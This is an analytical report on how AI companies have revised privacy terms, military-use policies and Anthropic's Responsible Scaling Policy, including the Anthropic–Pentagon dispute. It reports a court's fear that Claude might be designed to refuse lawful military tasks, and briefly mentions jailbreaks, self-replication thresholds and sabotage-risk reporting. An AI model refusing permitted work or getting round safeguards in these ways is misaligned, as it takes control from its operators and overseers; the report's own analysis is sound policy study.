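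The rule most relevant to changed promises is purpose limitation, which the law firm Cooley summarises as having a "specified, explicit and legitimate purpose" for using data. A company that collected data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one unless the person consents or a specific law allows it.

To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the company has to consider:

- how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one;
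- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned;
- how sensitive the data is;
- what the new use could mean for those people;
- what safeguards it has, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

If Wrenfield had users in Germany, it could argue that improving a chatbot is closely linked to running one, and it could point to its removal of names. The other factors favour the users, who typed their messages under the company's explicit promise not to train on them. Many of the messages concern health, and a model may memorise some of them. Wrenfield would probably fail the test and need consent, so a retroactive change that is arguable in the United States would be much harder to defend in Germany.

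A company also needs a legal ground for the training itself, and AI developers that do not ask for consent usually rely on legitimate interest. A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series* describes three tests: the interest must be real and specific, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. People's reasonable expectations count in the third test, so Wrenfield's old promise would weigh against the company in Europe even if the promise was too weak to enforce as a contract.

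People may also object to processing based on legitimate interest, for reasons related to their situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the objection. Health data and other sensitive data have extra protection, and a company often needs explicit consent to use them.

### Meta's training on Europeans' posts

Meta's plan to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU became the main test of these rules. Meta announced the plan in 2024, citing legitimate interest as its legal basis. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, and that June Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU.

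That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in an opinion that legitimate interest could in principle be a legal basis for AI training, but that regulators had to judge each case on its facts. In April 2025 Meta revived its plan and announced that it would start on 27 May. It notified users and offered them an objection form. The Irish regulator, which had asked for changes, let the plan go ahead.

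The consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training its AI on users' posts. The court refused on 23 May, four days before the training was due to begin. After a preliminary review, it found that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing its AI and no equally effective but less intrusive way to do it. The posts were already public, Meta had taken steps to make individuals harder to identify, and users could object or make their posts private.

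The consumer centre had also relied on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that stops the largest platforms from combining a person's data across services without consent. The court did not think Meta was doing this, because the company was putting Facebook and Instagram data into one training set without linking any particular person's records.

The reasoning is weakest for people who appear in other users' posts. Someone without a Facebook account received no notification and may not know that a cousin described their illness in a public comment in 2012, so they can hardly object to the comment's use.

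The ruling was also only preliminary and covered a single plan. But it let Meta begin training as announced and led Hamburg's data-protection commissioner to drop urgent proceedings against the company. In August another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein, rejected a similar application by the Dutch foundation SOMI. It found that the matter was not urgent enough for an injunction, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful.

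The Cologne ruling would do little to help Wrenfield, because the court relied heavily on the posts being public. Wrenfield's users typed into a private chat after the company had promised not to train on what they wrote.

A company can lose an obligation without changing its own policy if legislators amend the law behind it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would confirm in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI. It would also narrow the definition of personal data. The EU's data-protection authorities strongly opposed the new definition in a joint opinion in February 2026, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *Data protection update*.

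### The UK regulator's intervention in 2026

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has mostly tried to change companies' practices by negotiating with them. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026), the ICO credited its work with changes to AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Some changes improved transparency and security, and others paused data processing until the company could meet its legal obligations, as when LinkedIn delayed training on UK members' data.

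On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handle personal data or committed to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the regulator had chosen eleven developers in 2025 for their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

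*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO told developers they must identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, explain it meaningfully, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The companies' commitments are similar to these requirements.

Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users, people without an account whose information may be in its training data. The policy now explains the separate purposes for which Anthropic uses personal data to develop a model. Apple has said it will add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and to its written assessment of legitimate interest.

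Both changes improve the companies' disclosures. A clear statement of purpose also lets a regulator compare any later use with it. However, better disclosure does not remove anyone's data from a training set, and neither example involves asking people for consent.

Some of the ten companies have so far only promised to act, and they may not do so. These promises differ from a statement on a company's website because the ICO is monitoring them and can investigate. Since February 2026 it has also been able to demand technical reports on models and summon witnesses (Hersey, 2026, *UK data watchdog to use new powers*). Those powers could help it find out what went into a training run, which users cannot do themselves.

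The ICO also made the unusual admission that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data-protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government. This could lead to better methods or looser law. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds that the UK's expectations broadly match the EU's but differ in practical detail, documentation and the treatment of sensitive data. A company that trains one model for both markets has to satisfy both regulators.

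### When a court overrides the promise

In May 2025 OpenAI stopped deleting temporary ChatGPT conversations and those that users had told it to delete, because a court had ordered it to keep them. Its policy of normally removing these conversations from its systems within 30 days had not changed.

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper and other publishers argued that the chats OpenAI was deleting might show people using ChatGPT to access their articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output data it would otherwise delete, including data that users had asked it to remove. OpenAI objected that this would force it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

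The order affected people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise and Edu customers or developers whose agreements with OpenAI provided for no retention. OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate system and limited access to a small legal and security team. Its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but this did not erase the chats it had already stored.

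It would be unfair to equate this with Wrenfield's edit, because OpenAI gained nothing from keeping the chats and fought the order. US courts routinely require parties to a lawsuit to preserve evidence, and a company cannot escape that duty by promising its customers something else. OpenAI's privacy policy had also said that legal requirements could affect how long it kept data, so the company arguably stayed within its own terms.

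But few people who pressed "delete" would have been thinking of that exception. Someone who deleted a conversation about an illness on 20 May had no warning from OpenAI that it would stay on a server. The company publicly explained the order on 5 June, about three weeks after Wang issued it. By then it had been defending the lawsuit for well over a year and could have foreseen a demand for its records.

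If OpenAI had worded its promise carefully, it would have put the exception next to the 30-day figure, with words such as "unless a court orders us to keep it". It would also have mentioned that it was already in litigation where chats might be evidence, and committed to telling users promptly, inside the product, if deletion stopped. Users could then have considered the risk when deciding what to type.

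But disclosure would not have stopped OpenAI from holding the chats. A firm can be sure it has nothing to preserve only if it never stores the text, as OpenAI's zero-retention customers had arranged. Ordinary ChatGPT users could delete their chats, but OpenAI could honour those deletions only while the court allowed it.

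## Changed rules on what models may be used for

Users whose deleted chats stayed on OpenAI's servers could at least complain or close their accounts, but usage policies matter most to people who aren't the company's users.

If Wrenfield drops its ban on mass surveillance, its customers gain, and the people those customers may now watch have no agreement with Wrenfield to rely on. US contract law sometimes lets outsiders enforce a contract written for their benefit, but these people would have to show that Wrenfield and its customer intended the contract to benefit them, and they are unlikely to succeed.

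Suppose a police force wants to use Wrenfield's model to search a city's camera footage. Wrenfield could delete its ban. It could replace the ban with a general standard, such as "Customers must respect people's rights", and decide that the force's plans meet it. Or it could leave the ban on its website and sign a contract that exempts only this force. The exemption would need the agreement of only Wrenfield and the police, who both want it.

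Companies can have good reasons for making exceptions, because safeguards written for the general public can easily obstruct specialists whose job is to prevent the same harm. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside suppliers to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

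### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare" from the policy. According to the business news site Verdict, OpenAI now told customers not to use its service "to harm yourself or others", for instance to "develop or use weapons".

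OpenAI replaced its ban on military use with a general standard against harming others, while keeping a ban on weapons. The change mattered most for military work that does not involve building or firing weapons, such as planning supplies or translating intercepted messages. The old wording barred customers from doing this work for an army. Under the new wording, OpenAI has to judge whether the work harms others, which is often unclear. For example, a summary of intelligence reports injures nobody directly, but an officer may use it to choose a target.

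OpenAI explained that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure widely used open-source software. It was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this, and the company wanted "to provide clarity". Few supporters of a military ban would want it to stop repairs to software that power stations rely on, but OpenAI could have solved this problem with an exception for defensive security work. It preferred broad principles, which its spokesperson called "easily grasped and relevant in numerous contexts", according to OODA Loop.

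In the AI Now Institute's *OpenAI quietly deletes ban on using ChatGPT for military and warfare*, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the new policy's language "remains vague". She also raised questions about how OpenAI would enforce it. Although "military and warfare" is a broad category, the old ban was easier to check because an outsider can usually tell whether a customer is an army.

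OpenAI's defence work soon went well beyond securing software. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the arms maker Anduril to improve defences against drones, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against developing weapons unless the rule covers only offensive ones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. A year later the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). OpenAI may not have had any of this in mind in January 2024, but its old policy would have ruled out most of it.

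### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that included four "Applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause "overall harm", and uses that contravene international law and human rights. The list was still online on 30 January 2025 (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*).

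On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. It now promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025).

The old list was partly vague too. Governments disagree about which surveillance norms are internationally accepted, so Google always had some room to interpret that item. The item on weapons was much firmer. If an army had asked Google in 2019 to build a missile-aiming system, the list would have required Google to refuse. Under the 2025 text, Google could agree if it considered the oversight and due diligence "appropriate".

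When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred it to a company blog post that did not mention the dropped promises, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance*. Google argued in the post that "democracies should lead in AI development". This is a serious argument for working with democratic governments, which may have to defend themselves against less scrupulous states, but it does not explain why Google could no longer name any military or surveillance work it would refuse.

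The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) similarly accused Google of breaking its promise and replacing it with vague language. AlterNet reported that Parul Koul, a Google engineer and union leader, spoke of "long-standing employee sentiment" against being "in the business of war". Employees had the most reason to feel let down, since their protest had produced the pledge and some had presumably taken or kept jobs because of it.

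Google also had a commercial reason to change its rules. According to *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, Google's 2018 pledge had set it apart from Amazon and Microsoft, its competitors for government contracts.

### Meta's exception for the United States and its allies

Meta publishes the weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model) of its Llama models, so anyone who accepts its licence can download Llama and run it privately. Its acceptable use policy bans uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that, despite this ban, US defence and national-security agencies and the contractors supporting them, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. It made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

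Meta kept the ban for everyone else. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would be safer and more competitive with China if American open models became the world's standard. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta said they did not have permission.

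The Chinese case showed how weak the ban was, since Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded model or switch it off. Its policy mainly restrains those who care about complying with a licence, including American defence contractors, which is why they needed the exception. Critics also doubted that such models were suitable for military work. Researchers at the AI Now Institute had argued a month earlier that models trained on large amounts of personal data could let adversaries exploit that data.

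### Anthropic's looser rules for the military

Anthropic also relaxed its rules for government customers. In June 2024 it announced contract exceptions that would let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It said its other restrictions would remain, including those on weapons and "malicious cyber operations".

By January 2026 the exceptions had grown. The California court found that the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and permitted "offensive cyber operations" and some intelligence collection. Anthropic may not consider lawful military hacking malicious, but someone who read only the 2024 announcement would probably not have guessed that the company allowed it.

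From the start, the Pentagon's version had banned "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons select and attack people without human control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It had no access to the military's prompts or to the risk scores that the government version of Claude recorded for them. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the news.

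Even these limits may have been negotiable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had discussed an exception to one of the limits at a meeting in December 2025. He said the military would have had to telephone Anthropic "in real time" for permission. Michael cited this as evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. If his account is accurate, Anthropic was also prepared to waive one of its firmest rules case by case, and the public would have had no way of knowing when it did.

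### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The talks had begun in autumn 2025, when the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

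Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without supervision. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can lawfully buy some commercial records of people's movements, and a model could combine these with other records into a profile of almost everyone in a city.

The Department held that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use its tools within the law. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute put the case well in a statement from the institute. He argued that a company may decline the government's business, but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". A commander who relies on a model in combat has good reason to worry that its restrictions will apply in situations its maker did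 not foresee.

But "all lawful uses" is also a general standard, and the Department can partly change it. Some of the limits on autonomous weapons are in the Department's own directives, which it can revise without asking Congress. Accepting the phrase would have moved the power to amend the rules from Anthropic to the Department.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Department would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. Alternatively, the Department might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military needs it.

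Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Anthropic is the only American company to have received the supply-chain label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

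OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". His opinion deserves somewhat less weight because he was a competitor who had just lost the contract.

The government acted inconsistently afterwards. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

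### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the Department had designated it under two procurement laws. Challenges to designations under these laws go to different courts, so the company sued in both on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The law in question concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was one. A model does not change once the Department has installed it, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Lin accepted that the Department is free to choose another supplier.

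The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, upholding the Department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks that the Department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

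That fear is harder to dismiss than the claim about remote control, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could make the next one less willing to do certain work. But the Department and its cloud suppliers test every version before approving it. Anthropic had also argued openly for its limits in the contract, and a company planning secret sabotage would have had more reason to sign without objecting.

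Neither case is over. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was still pending in October.

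For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling has lifted the ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work to other models by that month.

Anthropic refused to drop its two limits and told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant those two rules, because keeping them cost far more than dropping them would have. It doesn't show whether Anthropic meant the restrictions it had already given up.

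The case also gives other companies a reason to avoid firm rules. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Department "beyond what is in the law". Other suppliers might conclude that leaving out such terms is safer than having to defend them later.

### What an outsider can detect

A deleted rule is the easiest change to spot because companies publish their usage policies, and anyone with an old copy can compare it with the current page. The Intercept noticed OpenAI's edit within two days. GigaLaw's *Google Drops Pledge Against Using AI for Weapons Development, Surveillance* describes how reporters recovered Google's old list from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.

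When a company replaces a rule with a general standard, outsiders cannot see how the company applies it. Someone at Google has to decide whether the oversight of a particular military project is "appropriate", and the public will usually not learn the reasons, or even that the question came up. Google could become stricter or more lenient over time without changing the standard's wording.

Outsiders may never find out about a private exception. Meta announced its exception, and Anthropic announced in 2024 that it would make some. But many details of Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon became public only because the two sides went to court. If they had agreed in March 2026, the telephone arrangement might still be unknown.

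This gives companies an incentive to waive strict rules privately instead of changing them publicly. OpenAI drew headlines for changing its public policy, while a company that keeps a strict policy on its website but waives it in private contracts may look more principled than it is. Readers comparing usage policies should therefore ask whether a company makes exceptions, and for whom, before giving it credit for a strict rule.

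### Whether the people affected could have agreed

When a company relaxes a usage policy, it cannot claim that the people its models are used on consented to the change. Companies defend changes to their data terms by pointing out that users clicked "accept" or kept using the product. But someone whom an agency tracks with the help of a language model got no notice of the change, had no account to close, and probably cannot find out which model the agency used.

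The company was not necessarily wrong to permit the use without consent. Carmakers sell vehicles to the police without asking everyone the police might chase, and society relies on laws and courts to prevent abuse. But the company has to justify the permission on other grounds, such as the good the use will do and the limits on the customer's conduct.

Thayer's argument about accountability is one such ground. Voters choose the government, legislators set limits on surveillance and war, and officials answer for what they do. An AI company's executives answer to far fewer of the people affected. Accountability to voters gives officials some authority to decide on behalf of citizens, including those who disagree. That authority is weaker where the law is out of date, as Amodei believes it is on surveillance, and where secrecy prevents voters from learning what officials have done.

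It does not help people in other countries, who cannot vote in American elections but are the most likely targets of American weapons and foreign intelligence. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covers only Americans, so it would not have protected people elsewhere even if the Pentagon had accepted and followed it.

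## Safety frameworks and their escape clauses: how three companies revised them

The people a safety framework protects have as little say over its wording as people filmed by police have over a usage policy. But many frameworks, unlike usage policies, include a promise by the company to stop its own work in stated circumstances.

### If a threshold, then a safeguard

Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments". Wrenfield might write one like this: "If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, we will install filters that reliably block such requests, and we will not release the model until they work." Wrenfield could later weaken this promise by raising the threshold, accepting less reliable filters or removing the duty to wait. It could also keep the wording but judge more leniently whether a model has reached the threshold.

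The promise burdens a company because it must delay a launch until the required safeguards are ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, explains that such policies were meant to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A team can get staff and money for its filters more easily if the launch depends on them. Anthropic reports that its policy had this effect for chemical and biological weapons, pushing it to build better classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers).

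Thresholds proved harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. When a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, its managers have to decide whether the commitment tied to that threshold applies.

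### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and was meant for more capable models. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First thresholds, safety levels and pause commitment |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer test interval, less specific rules on tests and safeguards, wider exception for rivals' conduct, new threshold for AI research |
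| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes, AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment replaced, Risk Reports and Roadmap introduced |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded, freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
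| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again, new rules on redactions and on who sees full reports |

Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

Some smaller changes also matter. In version 2.0, Anthropic changed a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently from an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards to a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. It no longer thought ASL-3 was necessary at the threshold it had originally set. In the notes to version 2.1, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. This meant it could develop a model before deciding how to test for the next safety level.

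### The requirements Anthropic missed

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also reported four ways in which it had not fully complied with version 1.0. It had finished its latest tests three days past the three-month deadline. It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without first amending the policy, as was arguably required. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods.

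Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques look the most serious, because without them a test can underestimate a model's abilities and fail to show that it has crossed a threshold. The three-day delay looks the least serious, and Anthropic said its teams used the time to improve the tests.

Version 2.0 doubled the interval to six months. It still separately required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but it replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of how much a model might improve. Anthropic argued that the science of testing could not support a precise margin and that the short interval had led to rushed work.

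Those reasons are plausible, but a grace period of a week or two would also have dealt with a three-day delay. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing lapses that outsiders would have struggled to find. It also judged them by the rules in force at the time and applied the longer interval only from then on. Still, a company that responds to a missed deadline by extending it gives its staff less reason to take the next one seriously.

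### A wider exception for rivals' conduct

The pause commitment that Anthropic gave up in 2026 was never quite unconditional, though people often describe it that way. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic would have had to consult governments and justify its decision publicly.

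In version 2.0, Anthropic widened this exception in a footnote. It said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. The other developer could be an ordinary competitor, and catastrophe did not have to be imminent. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

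The main text gave a firmer impression. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Even the current policy describes the old one as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description overlooks the footnote and makes the 2026 rewrite look like a sharper change than it was, since Anthropic had begun sixteen months earlier to make its promise depend on competitors.

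### The security standard of May 2025

Under its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic promises to protect models from theft by some kinds of attackers but not others. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee with exceptional skills working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and called the change a minor revision.

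Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated the ASL-3 standard for the first time. It had therefore made the standard easier to meet just before having to meet it. The change counts as forward-looking under the definitions used here, because Anthropic made it before the standard took effect for any model. But the company must have known by then roughly how good its security was.

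Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the threat from weapons depended on large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument has some force, but an insider who stole the model and posted it online would give large numbers of people that access. Anthropic may have been right that this was unlikely, but it would have been more convincing if it had said so months earlier, when it was not about to launch.

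### What version 3.0 put in place of the pause

Two weeks before it published version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed one of its AI research thresholds. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Version 3.0, released on 24 February, removed the rule that Anthropic must stop if it lacked the required safeguards.

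Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the structure introduced that day, a table with one column for the company's own plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry column unilaterally, because a developer that stopped while others continued might leave the world less safe.

For some dangers, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for developers. It expects to meet its recommendation on models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, though it doesn't guarantee this. The gap is wider for models that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new kinds. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even well-funded groups could not misuse or steal such a model, probably with security close to SL4,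 a demanding level defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers.

The duty to delay remains in an appendix on competitors, which was already in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic promises to delay such a model while it has a clear lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, the delay lasts until Anthropic's own protections are at least as good. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

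Suppose Wrenfield adopted this policy and had two rivals a few months behind it, one careful and one careless. Wrenfield would have no clear lead and could not show that every competitor was careful, so it would have no duty to wait. The older versions required Anthropic to stop unless it could justify using the exception, but now it may continue unless it has evidence that one of the two conditions for delay applies. The commitment is weakest in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for.

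Anthropic can still choose to pause, which it made explicit in version 3.1 of its framework. In November 2026 it postponed a model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Anthropic weakened its duty to stop but took on new duties to explain itself. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and whether it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If the report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the existing danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. The stricter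 approval rule is a real check on that argument, although both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

The company also has to keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it describes as "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to make goals less ambitious merely because it cannot achieve them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before its target date. It had compared the system with the combined efforts of outsiders paid to look for them. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in reaching this goal, so it doesn't seem to have set itself an easy one, though missing it would not have broken a promise.

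GovAI cautiously welcomed the rewrite. It valued the transparency of the Roadmap and Risk Reports but noted that both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. On balance, it thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it would not follow in practice. It worried most that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. GovAI concluded that whether the change does more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors react.

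GovAI's argument about honesty is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old promise. Nobody had tested that, because Anthropic had managed to put ASL-3 in place without undue burden. The old commitment may also have been useful because it was uncomfortable, since Anthropic's managers would have had to amend it publicly before going ahead.

### More oversight, and a threshold that kept moving

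Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a highly capable model and the public version omitted important information. Version 3.2 partly closed this gap by letting the Trust request a review of all or part of any report at any time. Reviewers see an almost complete text and may publish criticism of Anthropic as long as they protect confidential details. But the Trust may also ask for a private review, which the public might never read.

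Version 3.4 tightened one requirement and loosened another. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version of a report, which it says it was already doing. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 employees. It said some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Anthropic relies on the employees who see the complete report to object if the public version leaves out too much, so a smaller group is a slightly weaker check.

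The most consequential edits concern the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic now considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. In its example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

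Version 3.0 did not make clear whether the doubling applied to progress in AI or to researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified progress. That made the threshold harder to reach, since researchers who work twice as fast may not produce twice the progress if they are short of computers. Anthropic described the edit as mostly clarification.

In version 3.4, Anthropic then decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, because the threshold is supposed to capture progress that is speeding up. The company listed the change again in its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, so readers could at least see that the rule had changed between reports.

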